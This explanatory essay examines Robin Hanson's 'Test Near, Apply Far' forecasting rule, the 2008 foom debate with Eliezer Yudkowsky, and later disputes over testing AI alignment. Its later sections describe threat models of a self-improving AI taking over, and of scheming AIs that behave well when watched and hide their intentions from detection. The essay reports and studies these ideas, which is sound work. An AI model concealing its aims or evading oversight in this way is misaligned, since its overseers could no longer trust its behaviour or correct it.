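# Robin Hanson's "Test Near, Apply Far" Rule for Forecasting AI

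## What does the rule say, and where did it come from?

"Test near, apply far" is a rule about which concepts to trust when forecasting something unfamiliar. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed it on 3 December 2008 in a short post on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. He argued that a new concept should prove useful on subjects people know well before anyone relies on it for subjects people know little about. Hanson wrote the post during a long public argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world before anyone could react.

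The argument took up about fifty posts, most of them from November and December 2008. An ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), reprints the posts and many of the comments the two men exchanged.

### The dispute over foom

"Foom," or "hard takeoff," is the debaters' term for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities that comes from the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea to I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter still. In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson summarized the reasoning as he understood it. People can change themselves only a little, mostly by thinking new thoughts, but a machine could rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware. The smarter it became, the faster it would improve. A system that grows at a faster rate eventually passes a slower one, however far behind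 it starts, so within a few days a computer with a large enough advantage might go from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Hanson had compared the same scenario to an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help itself build better ones. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing, but his team displaced almost nothing, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should bet on a small team of AIs if nobody would bet on UberTool.

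Hanson had grouped Engelbart's mouse with self-improving AI. Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare the two.

In *Setting the Stage*, posted on 18 November, Hanson listed the views he shared with Yudkowsky. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly on the route, with Hanson expecting emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains, to come before AI that programmers write by hand. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

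Waiting to see what happened would have done little to settle that disagreement. If the two estimates were exactly 1% and 10%, Hanson gave a 99% chance that no such takeover would ever happen and Yudkowsky gave 90%, so the absence of a takeover would favour Hanson by only 1.1 to 1. A takeover would favour Yudkowsky by ten to one, but by then the answer would be of little use to anyone. So it mattered a great deal how each man had arrived at his estimate.

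### From AI to method

Hanson traced the gap to the abstractions each of them used. An abstraction here is a concept or model that groups different things together to explain or predict them. Hanson said he preferred to apply standard methods to unusual topics, and that in this case he relied mostly on abstractions from economists who study growth. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own abstractions, which few other analysts had adopted and which were not "proven over a history of applications to diverse events". That complaint already contained most of the later rule. Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show why anyone else should value his abstractions.

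The next day, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson used a hammer to explain what makes an abstraction good. Its length, the mass of its head and a measure of its recoil help someone work out how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter to someone who wants to decorate a wall with it. Neither description is deeper, and each is useless for the other purpose. Hanson concluded that any abstraction should be judged by how well it serves the purpose at hand, and he claimed that studies of innovation and economic growth served well for thinking about the creation of machine minds.

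Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that choosing an abstraction is already a large part of making a prediction. Someone who groups several things is telling people to "lump these things together for predictive purposes". Hanson had grouped the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, with machine intelligence as the likely next member. Yudkowsky wrote that using one word for most of that list and for self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

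Yudkowsky also asked what the boundary was based on. A person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other humans. A chemist who had never seen a poisoning might predict the same thing from knowing how hemlock disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Both predictions use abstractions, but the chemist's is based on causes and would be more reliable if Socrates turned out to be an unusual human. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson had grouped his transitions by a shared outward feature, a sudden speedup in growth, and asked whether Hanson really wanted to group them that way.

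Hanson replied in the comments that his abstractions came from the economic growth literature, where thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades by trying to use them on other systems, and so were not an arbitrary list of past events. This is a good defence of the economists' models but a weaker one of the list, since Hanson said that he himself had tried to conceive of the major transitions as growth speedups.

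### The post of 3 December

*Test Near, Apply Far* is only a few paragraphs long and never mentions AI. Hanson began with three examples from other fields.

Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that companies with doubts about the method should test it on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time, and with other forecasting methods to compare against, rather than on the distant future.

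Then he imagined someone with a theory of the thinking behind Newton's or Einstein's great leaps. A theory that covers only a few geniuses is hard to examine, because so little is known about them. The theorist should look for more common moments of insight that the same theory, or a related one, applies to.

The last example came from cosmology. Astronomers see vast voids in the distant universe, and a theorist might propose a new kind of matter to fill them. Hanson would want the theorist to ask where such matter might exist nearby, or how someone could make it. He wouldn't have much confidence in applying the theory to the voids until someone had checked it against local data.

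The general argument goes in four steps:

1. New theories and abstractions are "way too easy" to generate. The world can be divided up in countless ways.
2. Being able to divide the world up in a certain way is no recommendation. An abstraction earns its place by giving insight that other abstractions do not easily give.
3. Finding out which abstractions do so requires vetting, that is, checking them against data and against their rivals. Vetting is easiest where people already know a lot.
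4. Where people know little, they cannot vet well. They have little choice but to use what has worked elsewhere, and "far is just the wrong place to try new things".

Hanson wanted abstractions to have a track record, but he did not demand proof. When Yudkowsky wrote the next day about abstractions that history can "verify", Hanson objected that this was a much higher bar than the "vet and validate" he had asked for.

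### A numerical illustration

Hanson gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate abstractions for some subject and 10 of them are good. A near test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The second test is independent of the first, so a bad abstraction that passed the first is no more likely than any other bad one to pass the second.

| Stage | Good ones left | Bad ones left | Share that are good |
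|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one near test | 9 | 49.5 | about 15% |
| After two near tests | 8.1 | about 2.5 | about 77% |

Each test multiplies the odds that a surviving abstraction is good by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%. Even so, about five in six abstractions that pass a single test are bad. This is a reason to value decades of use on many different systems, as Hanson did, and to give little weight to one good fit. The tests also need to be independent, because if the second reuses data from the first, the same bad abstractions pass again and the share of good ones stays near 15%.

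Suppose instead that the evidence comes from far away and is so weak that a test passes 55% of good abstractions and 45% of bad ones. One such test raises the share of good abstractions among those that pass from 1% to about 1.2%. It would take 29 independent far tests to match two near ones, and a forecaster waiting for the first AI to surpass humans will get only one.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 1%. Someone who thinks one in five of a careful theorist's new concepts is good will give an untested concept a 20% chance, which is higher than the table gives a concept that has passed one test. The rule is most compelling for people who share Hanson's view that few of the abstractions people think up are good. The example also assumes that an abstraction that is good near is also good far, which Yudkowsky did not accept.

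### What the rule allows

Hanson's rule excludes inventing a concept just to make sense of a far subject and then relying on it there without any other reason to trust it. As he put it to Yudkowsky, nobody should trust unvetted abstractions "just because it would be convenient to trust them". The rule allows new abstractions, even ones devised with a far subject in mind, so long as they "first show their value nearby". It also allows forecasts about distant or strange things. Hanson was happy to apply prediction markets to the far future once they had a record on ordinary questions.

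The rule also doesn't limit how startling a forecast may be. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that he expected machine intelligence to bring a greater break with the past than the agricultural and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky could have satisfied the rule and still predicted foom, by deriving it from concepts that had already worked well on other subjects.

Following the rule does not guarantee a good forecast. Hanson admitted in a comment that for some far events the near evidence may be too poor for anyone to do a decent job. Tested abstractions are still the best that people have in those cases.

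Hanson defined "near" as where "we know a lot" and "far" as where "we know little", though the terms are easy to misread as "soon" and "late". His examples of far include Newton, who lived in the past, and the cosmic voids, which exist now. A solar eclipse in 2100 is near by this definition, because astronomers know the orbits so well. The side effects of a drug that no human has yet taken are far, even if the trial starts next week.

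### The psychology of distance

One cause of the misreading is that Hanson had also used "near" and "far" in another sense. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Near/far thinking* lists *Test Near, Apply Far* among his posts on construal level theory, and he had published a post on that theory a week earlier. That post, *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (26 November), drew on a review of the theory, *The Psychology of Transcending the Here and Now* (Liberman and Trope, 2008). The theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel distant, whether in time, in space, in social terms or because they are hypothetical. The findings Hanson quoted include that students were more confident an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place later, and that people took greater risks in bets about the more distant future.

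Hanson inferred that people who think about distant futures will be too confident, rely too much on trends, theories and loose abstractions, and neglect details. He granted that a bias towards a certain view of the future does not show that the view is wrong. If he was right, the two posts together imply that people would be most confident in their theories where they have the least data to correct them.

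Recent tests have given little support to the psychological theory behind the rule. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested the theory's central claim on 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose whether to describe each activity by its purpose or by its concrete steps. The original study had found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations between the two groups, but the replication found 0.08, or about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. The effects of distance in space and of unlikelihood were too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but that effect vanished once the researchers accounted for the abstract answers sounding more positive. *Empirical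 Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 published studies picked at random failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory, in a commentary titled *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blame inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations of distance, and present a new experiment that found an effect of time. Inattention can hardly be the full explanation, since Calderon and colleagues got the same 0.08 after excluding everyone who failed a comprehension check. But they tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly, not whether it makes them overconfident, which is the claim Hanson needed.

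So distance in time may have a small effect on how people think, but that is weak support for claims about how they forecast AI. The rule doesn't depend on this effect. Hanson cites no psychology in his post of 3 December, and his argument about scarce data would hold even if people thought about next year exactly as they think about tomorrow.

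## Can an idea tested on familiar cases be trusted about unfamiliar ones?

Hanson's rule assumes that an abstraction that works where people know a lot will also work where they know little. Yudkowsky (2008) questioned this assumption in *The Weak Inside View* two weeks before Hanson posted the rule, and he returned to it as soon as the post appeared.

### Predicting the first humans

In his first comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before humans existed. The question led Hanson to admit that near evidence is sometimes too poor for a decent forecast.

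This was a significant concession, since the arrival of humans is one of the closest precedents for the arrival of machine minds. But it doesn't refute the rule, because Yudkowsky would still need another method that does better with the same evidence. An observer three million years ago might have guessed that a somewhat larger ape brain would lead to cities and rockets. But they could have made up equally good stories about crows, ants or octopuses, with no way to tell which to believe.

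The example does expose a gap in the rule. Hanson's post is about which concepts to use, and it offers little guidance on how confident to be in them when a case is very different from those they were tested on. The best-tested abstractions of that time were based on hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and they suggested that slow change would continue. An observer who trusted them completely would have been badly wrong. Allowing for a large chance of surprise would have avoided that error, though the observer still wouldn't have known what was coming.

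In the same comment, Yudkowsky asked whether the rule would have helped anyone foresee the financial crisis of 2008. Hanson's reply dealt only with human origins, but the crisis is the easier case for him. House prices had fallen before, in other countries and other decades, so a bank could have tested its mortgage models on those falls. Yudkowsky later made the better point that models in which house prices never fell had been standard in the industry. Wide use by professionals is therefore a poor substitute for success on varied data, though Hanson sometimes treated wide use as a sign of such success.

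### Newton, Einstein and the planets

Another reader of the post called its advice "almost perfectly wrong on almost every point". This reader argued that Newton and Einstein found it easier to test their theories far away and apply them nearby once measurements had improved. The history is roughly right. Newton checked his theory of gravity against the Moon and planets, and Einstein checked his against a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

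Astronomers had measured the planets for centuries, and few things on Earth moved so regularly or had such long records. Mercury's orbit was therefore near by Hanson's definition, unlike the behaviour of a falling leaf.

The reader's point about dark matter is harder to dismiss. The reader wrote that if a simple theory accounted for everything astronomers see at great distances, nobody would be very upset that its nearby predictions were impractical to test. Hanson could reply that such plentiful observations would count as near. That reply saves the rule, but people must then decide case by case how much data is enough, and a large part of the dispute about AI is over that question.

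### When several ideas fit the same past

Yudkowsky replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions* the day after Hanson's post. He wrote that he tried to use concepts that history could check, but that this was "just one trick in a library of methodologies". His main worry was that several abstractions can fit the same past data and still predict different futures.

Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, was one of his examples. He offered three readings of it:

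- Computing power simply grows with time.
- It grows with investment in factories and research. If investment has grown even faster than computing power, each extra dollar has been buying less.
- It grows with the effort of human researchers, who think at a certain speed.

All three could fit the record up to 2008. Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips for the previous fifty years. If only time matters, progress would have been the same. If the researchers' thinking matters, it would have been faster. If investment matters, the answer depends on how faster researchers change what a dollar of research buys.

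More testing on familiar cases would help with part of this problem. Spending on chips varies between firms and decades, so economists can check how closely progress follows spending. But nobody has varied how fast researchers think, which is what AI would change.

Yudkowsky took another example from endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that models the causes of technical progress. In one well-known version, new ideas come from combining old ones. If people combine N ideas three at a time, there are N!/(3!(N−3)!) possible combinations, where N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. A stock of 100 ideas gives 161,700 combinations, and 200 ideas give about 1.3 million. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so the pace of progress depends on how many people are exploring them.

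Yudkowsky objected that only this last step affects the result. If people can explore 1,000 combinations a year, they will explore 1,000 whether there are 161,700 combinations or 1.3 million. They will also explore 1,000 if ideas combine in pairs, which gives 4,950 combinations from 100 ideas. Growth data that fit one version will fit the others equally well, so the data support the assumption that there are more ideas than people can explore, but they don't test the formula. Yudkowsky doubted even that assumption, at least for good ideas, and wrote that his friends in venture capital would laugh at it.

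Hanson asked whether this meant that the whole field was useless as a source of abstractions, or that Yudkowsky's own abstractions were just as good. He reminded Yudkowsky that he had asked only for vetting, and that "there is no free lunch in vetting". His reply is fair as far as it goes, because a formula that adds nothing to an economist's model is no reason to believe a rival model that nobody has tried on anything.

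Yudkowsky's own evidence had the same weakness. He argued that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size, because human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains but far more capable. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. The comparison also fits the explanation that language and shared culture made the difference, which would have quite different implications for a machine working alone.

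An abstraction can also fit the past well and still leave people unsure how to apply it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and used Moore's Law to work out when computers would match it. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec expected AI by about 2008, but it had not arrived by then, even though that year's supercomputers were more powerful than he had predicted. Moravec had spent much less effort on whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain, or whether that much would be enough. Testing Moore's Law more thoroughly would not have answered either question.

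### When the causes change

Even a single, well-tested pattern can break if its causes change. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argued that the right method of prediction depends on the kind of problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand each part precisely. Someone planning a project that resembles many earlier ones should expect it to go about as those did, since people are usually too optimistic about their own case. But if the underlying causes have changed, Yudkowsky thought, people will only argue about which past cases are similar. All they can do then is take what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments fall heavily on one side.

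He applied it to Moore's Law. Human engineers produced the trend, so all the data come from brains running at the same speed. He was confident that progress would speed up if minds that ran a million times faster replaced the engineers, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down. He would not predict how much it would speed up or what shape the curve would take.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method had no track record. Yudkowsky wondered how well such reasoning had worked when it conflicted with a trend, and he could not think of a historical case.

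Hanson accepted that trends can fail. In a comment, he gave a 25% to 50% chance that his own series of growth transitions would fail to continue roughly as before. He gave less than a 1% chance to a sudden takeover by a single AI. If such a takeover counts as a break in the series, he must have thought that a break had less than a 4% chance of taking that form (1% divided by 25%). Both men thought the trend might well fail, but they disagreed about what to believe if it did.

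The earlier numerical example can show how a change of causes affects the rule. The candidates and near tests stay the same, but now an abstraction that is good near has only some chance of being good far, and one that is bad near is also bad far. The table gives the share of surviving abstractions that are good far.

| Chance of carrying over | After one near test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
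| 100% | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 8% | 38% | 49% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 8% | 10% |

However many near tests an abstraction passes, its chance of being right about the far case can't exceed the chance that near success carries over. If that chance is 10%, a third test is hardly worth running, but an abstraction that has passed two tests is still about eight times as likely to be good as an untested one at the original 1%. Yudkowsky's new abstractions are more likely to be right only if they start with much better odds. If one in five of them is right about the far case, they are more reliable than the twice-tested abstractions whenever the chance of carrying over is below about 26%.

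An idea that passes tests on very different systems can be more likely to hold in unfamiliar cases, because some of those systems will have had different causes. Such tests are a better argument for Hanson's growth models than the number of economists who use them.

### An abstraction about the wrong subject

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky took up the question again in a written conversation in 2021. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and had neglected how much "messier" such abstractions become in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that a forecaster learns little from messiness without some idea of which way it will push the result. Ngo thought it would predictably push the result away from whatever the abstraction implies.

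Yudkowsky did admit a mistake, but he described it as making "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". He had not foreseen that developers could get powerful AI by training on huge numbers of chips, without self-improvement. He thought the argument about self-improvement was still correct and that other things had happened first.

Ngo answered that a forecast also assumes, without stating it, that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. If that assumption is false, so is the forecast. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly. A forecaster using Hanson's rule therefore needs to test the abstraction and also have evidence that it describes what will matter most. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power failed on this second point.

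Yudkowsky was supporting strong claims about future AI with expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. Ngo then asked for successful advance predictions from the theory, which is very close to asking for a near test. Yudkowsky offered the predictions that people want some things more than others and that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. He also argued that there are only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and humans, so people must reason from those or fall back on theories they haven't stated.

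These predictions are true, but nearly every rival theory of behaviour makes them too. If 90% of good theories and 85% of bad ones pass a test, passing it raises the odds that a theory is good by only about 6%. Ngo's request was reasonable, and Yudkowsky didn't meet it.

### From today's AI to stronger AI

Researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, now have the same argument. They can test their methods on existing models, but they disagree about how much the results imply for much more capable systems.

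Thane Ruthenis (2023) took an extreme position in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He argued that language models are a different class of system from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can model the world and pursue goals as humans do, and that people confuse the two because both are called "AI". By analogy, he wrote that studying gorilla brains doesn't help much in winning a moral philosophy debate against a human. He thought language models were safe because they lacked general ability, and for the same reason he expected no "stellar scientific discoveries" from them.

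That expectation turned out to be wrong in 2026, when language models proved famous open problems in mathematics. This also damages the larger argument. Either models can make major discoveries without the hidden plotting that worried Ruthenis, or today's models already belong to his dangerous class, and in both cases researchers learn something relevant by studying them. The good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is still little evidence that much stronger systems would behave well, a weaker claim that one of his critics was willing to accept.

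Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a more careful version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, separates the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers have to align the AI before that point, and the alignment must hold afterward, in conditions where they can't safely test it. They compare testing an AI beforehand to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted with a country. Bob knows the townspeople can still stop him, so his good conduct proves little. Researchers could try to fake the real situation for an AI, but whether the fake is good enough depends on an "untested theory" of how its mind works.

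A capable AI might behave better when it is being watched, which is a reason to expect some safety tests on familiar cases to be poor guides to its behavior in unfamiliar ones. Hanson's examples, such as the planets, don't have this problem because the things being studied don't change their behavior when observed.

In *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* and the discussion below it, Boaz Barak (2025) argued that AI would take on more important work gradually over many generations, like an intern who rises through the ranks. If safety methods were failing, people would see failures of growing size well before a catastrophe. Barak, who works on AI safety, didn't assume that anyone would fix these failures, but he thought it unlikely that every generation would hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

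Another participant in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that the risk was high, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That's true, but we know it from experience, because people have shipped many machines there.

The most specific reply to Barak described two levels of ability. Scheming AIs above the lower level are good enough to avoid detection, and those above the higher level could also take over. If the gap between the levels is wide, researchers can study only the schemers that are bad at hiding, and their methods must then work on all the others. Gradual progress doesn't remove this problem. A method with a 95% chance of still working on each new generation of AI would have about a 60% chance of working on all of the first ten. Barak's answer works if researchers notice and repair each failure, so the disagreement is about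 whether failures will stay visible.

Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, argued that the idea of getting only "one shot" at alignment makes sense only if current AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything. She thought this required a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky told her that his argument didn't depend on one. He has a point, because an AI could gradually gain the ability to take over and still behave differently once it had that ability. Collier's other objection is harder to answer. She called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because the book uses facts about present systems to argue that AI will be dangerous, but treats the methods that have improved those systems as irrelevant to later ones.

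Evidence from current systems has become more encouraging. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another reply to the book, cites research showing that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, generalized well. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's models have shown close to zero measured misbehaviour when acting as agents since Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also argues that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly says that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

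Alignment methods have passed a series of near tests, and each new generation of models has also been a small test of whether the methods carry over to new systems. None of those steps involved systems whose work people could no longer check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that safety is harder to demonstrate than ability. One success shows that a model can do something, but safety researchers must show that it won't do harmful things, even in conditions their evaluations left out. After a thousand tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

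### What Yudkowsky offered instead

If near tests are not enough, forecasters need other checks on their reasoning. Yudkowsky described his own in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* on 9 December 2008. He tried to imagine several possible futures and asked whether his analysis allowed or ruled out each one. He preferred conclusions that he could reach by several separate routes, so that one mistake wouldn't invalidate them. He also checked whether he could shorten an argument to fit on a T-shirt, as a sign that it didn't depend on many details all being true.

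Having several arguments adds little unless they are independent. Three independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being right give a 27% chance that at least one is right. If all three need the same premise, such as an absence of diminishing returns, that chance could be barely above 10%.

Another of his tools was the "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a narrow range of outcomes. "You won't win the lottery" is one. Yudkowsky argued in the same way that an AI's explosive self-improvement will probably take either less than a week or more than a century. A processor running at 2 billion steps a second performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he saw no reason for the number required to fall in between.

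The result depends on the starting range. Yudkowsky mentioned the scale from the Planck time, a tiny natural unit of time in physics, to the age of the universe. That covers about 61 powers of ten, so if each is equally likely, the four in the middle have a combined probability of about 7%. But no processor can improve itself in less than one step. Starting from a single step leaves 27 powers of ten, which raises the probability of the same four to 15%. Someone who starts from how long firms, technologies and economies have taken to grow would give those four a much higher probability. Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument.

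Finally, Yudkowsky asked himself three things about any strong prediction: what he thought he knew and why, how worried he was about having to explain a failure later, and how indignant he would be if the prediction failed despite his reasoning. These are sensible ways to gauge one's confidence, but they add no new data, and a person can be sincerely indignant and still wrong. He claimed only that antipredictions backed by several simple arguments made him "slightly less nervous" about going beyond vetted abstractions.

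Hanson had already warned against inferring much from models that predict explosive growth in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, on 4 December. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grows either so slowly that investors lose most of their million dollars or so fast that they make billions. Even a 0.1% chance of the fast case seems to justify the investment, since 0.1% of $5 billion is $5 million. The mistake is to ignore how few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Similarly, Hanson wrote, being able to find models in which AI explodes "says little about if it will actually happen".

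Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but he replied that no universal law prevents it, since companies such as Microsoft and Google had taken off. He also thought AI differed from a business plan because an AI's output would feed back into its own design. Hanson answered that economies have such loops too. Better transport lets people trade over longer distances and specialize more, including in making better transport, and economists had been modelling such feedback for years.

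## Which models of AI growth pass the test?

Hanson had modelled some of these feedback loops himself. In the comments on *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky returned to his question about researchers who run on computer chips and asked whether anyone had vetted the abstractions Hanson would use to answer it. Hanson pointed him to a paper of his own, which he called early and crude but "the sort of approach I think promising".

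Yudkowsky complained that the paper's machine workers were cheap but never faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it became "unvetted", and whether Hanson could state his criterion "aloud for all to hear". If Hanson couldn't, Yudkowsky thought, he might be using the rule only against models whose conclusions he disliked. Both men had a model of AI growth by then, so we can check whether Hanson applied the rule selectively.

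### Hanson's machine workforce

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the paper by saying that it confirmed "simple intuitions" about machines that can replace human workers. The full version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Hanson's main change was to define labour as the sum of human workers and machines that can do the same work. Investors buy machine workers only once computers are cheap enough, and keep buying them for as long as they earn as much as other computers do.

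The growth rate g then has two formulas, one for each period:

- Before machine workers: g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)
- After: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Here a and n are the growth rates of general technology and the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed 1% growth in technology, 1.5% growth in population and computer prices that halve every two years. The economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers and 45% a year after, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The top of the fraction becomes five times as large because the supply of labour depends on falling computer prices instead of human births. The bottom roughly halves because the economy can build workers out of its own output, as it builds factories.

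The 45% figure comes from a version of Hanson's model in which technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, although Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had used learning by doing, in which productivity rises with practice. Learning by doing appears only as a variation. In that variation, if machines take over enough human work to lower labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate keeps rising. Hanson set this variation aside to keep his estimates conservative.

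A standard growth model with a standard account of technical progress can produce the accelerating growth that Yudkowsky expected, though in the whole economy rather than in one AI. Hanson's main version rules this out by assuming diminishing returns to all inputs together. He chose that assumption so that growth would stay steady, as it had for half a century. That's a sensible way to describe the past, but whether growth would stay steady was part of the dispute.

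### Yudkowsky's faster researchers

Yudkowsky set out his model on 5 December in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He began with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. If the friend spends the interest, his income hardly changes, but if he keeps reinvesting it, his wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used "strong recursion" only for the second case, in which each gain raises the rate of further gains.

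Chip engineers already used computers in 2008, but Yudkowsky didn't think this created a strong feedback loop. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018 would shorten the doubling time of computing power from 18 months to perhaps 17. He then imagined that the engineers and everyone else on the planet were emulations running on Intel's chips.

Let s be the speed of computers. In the ordinary world, s = e<sup>t</sup>, where t is calendar time. Yudkowsky assumed that progress really depends on y, the time the researchers have experienced, so s = e<sup>y</sup>. Researchers running at speed s experience time s times as fast, which gives:

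dy/dt = s = e<sup>y</sup>, and so y = −ln(C − t)

Since y is experienced time and not computing power, the equation for speed has a different form: ds/dt = s<sup>2</sup>, so s = 1/(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Both y and s become infinite when t reaches C.

Each doubling in speed takes the researchers 18 months of their own time, but fewer calendar months than the one before. If they move to better chips continuously, the first doubling takes about 13 calendar months, the second takes 6.5, and speed becomes infinite after 26. Yudkowsky instead described researchers who upgrade only at each doubling, so the doublings take 18 calendar months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36.

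He knew that infinite speed was physically impossible and meant the equation to hold only while Moore's Law would otherwise have stayed exponential. Obstacles would still slow the researchers, but only briefly in calendar time. He imagined a ten-year stall in chip progress starting in 2020. If speeds had doubled every 18 months since 2008, the emulations would be running 256 times as fast by then, and the stall would last about two weeks.

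Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and meant it only as an illustration. The scenario also doesn't support the idea that one AI would overtake everyone else, because everyone in it speeds up together.

### When feedback outweighs diminishing returns

Hanson replied that a feedback loop doesn't always make growth accelerate. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. A more general equation shows how strong the feedback has to be:

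ds/dt = s<sup>1+φ</sup>, with s = 1 at the start

The growth rate is s<sup>φ</sup>, where φ is the strength of the feedback minus the strength of diminishing returns. If doubling computer speed doubles the research effort, the feedback is 1. If it also doubles the effort needed for the next 1% improvement, diminishing returns are 1 and φ is zero. Yudkowsky's model has a feedback of 1 and no diminishing returns, so φ is 1. In the table, one unit of time is the 26 months from his example.

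| φ | Speed at time t | After one unit | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (1 + t/2)<sup>2</sup> | 2.25 | Grows at a falling percentage rate |
| 0 | e<sup>t</sup> | 2.72 | Grows at a constant percentage rate |
| 0.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)<sup>2</sup> | 4 | Becomes infinite at t = 2 |
| 1 | 1/(1 − t) | Infinite | Becomes infinite at t = 1 |

For any positive φ, speed becomes infinite at t = 1/φ. Every row has a feedback loop, but it produces an explosion only if the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns.

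Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that a gradual takeoff would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", and that an AI would more likely either stall or explode. Only φ = 0 gives exactly exponential growth, but many nearby values give similar growth for decades. With φ at 0.05, speed takes 43 years to become infinite, and the growth rate is only 41% higher after speed has risen a thousandfold. With a negative φ, the growth rate falls but speed keeps rising, and at −0.5 it rises 36-fold in about 22 years.

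Past spending on chips is evidence about diminishing returns. If research effort had to double with each doubling of computing power to keep progress steady, the diminishing-returns parameter is 1, and a fixed number of researchers running on ever faster chips would produce only ordinary exponential growth. In one of Yudkowsky's readings of Moore's Law, investment grew even faster than computing power. If investment is a fair measure of research effort, φ is negative on that reading.

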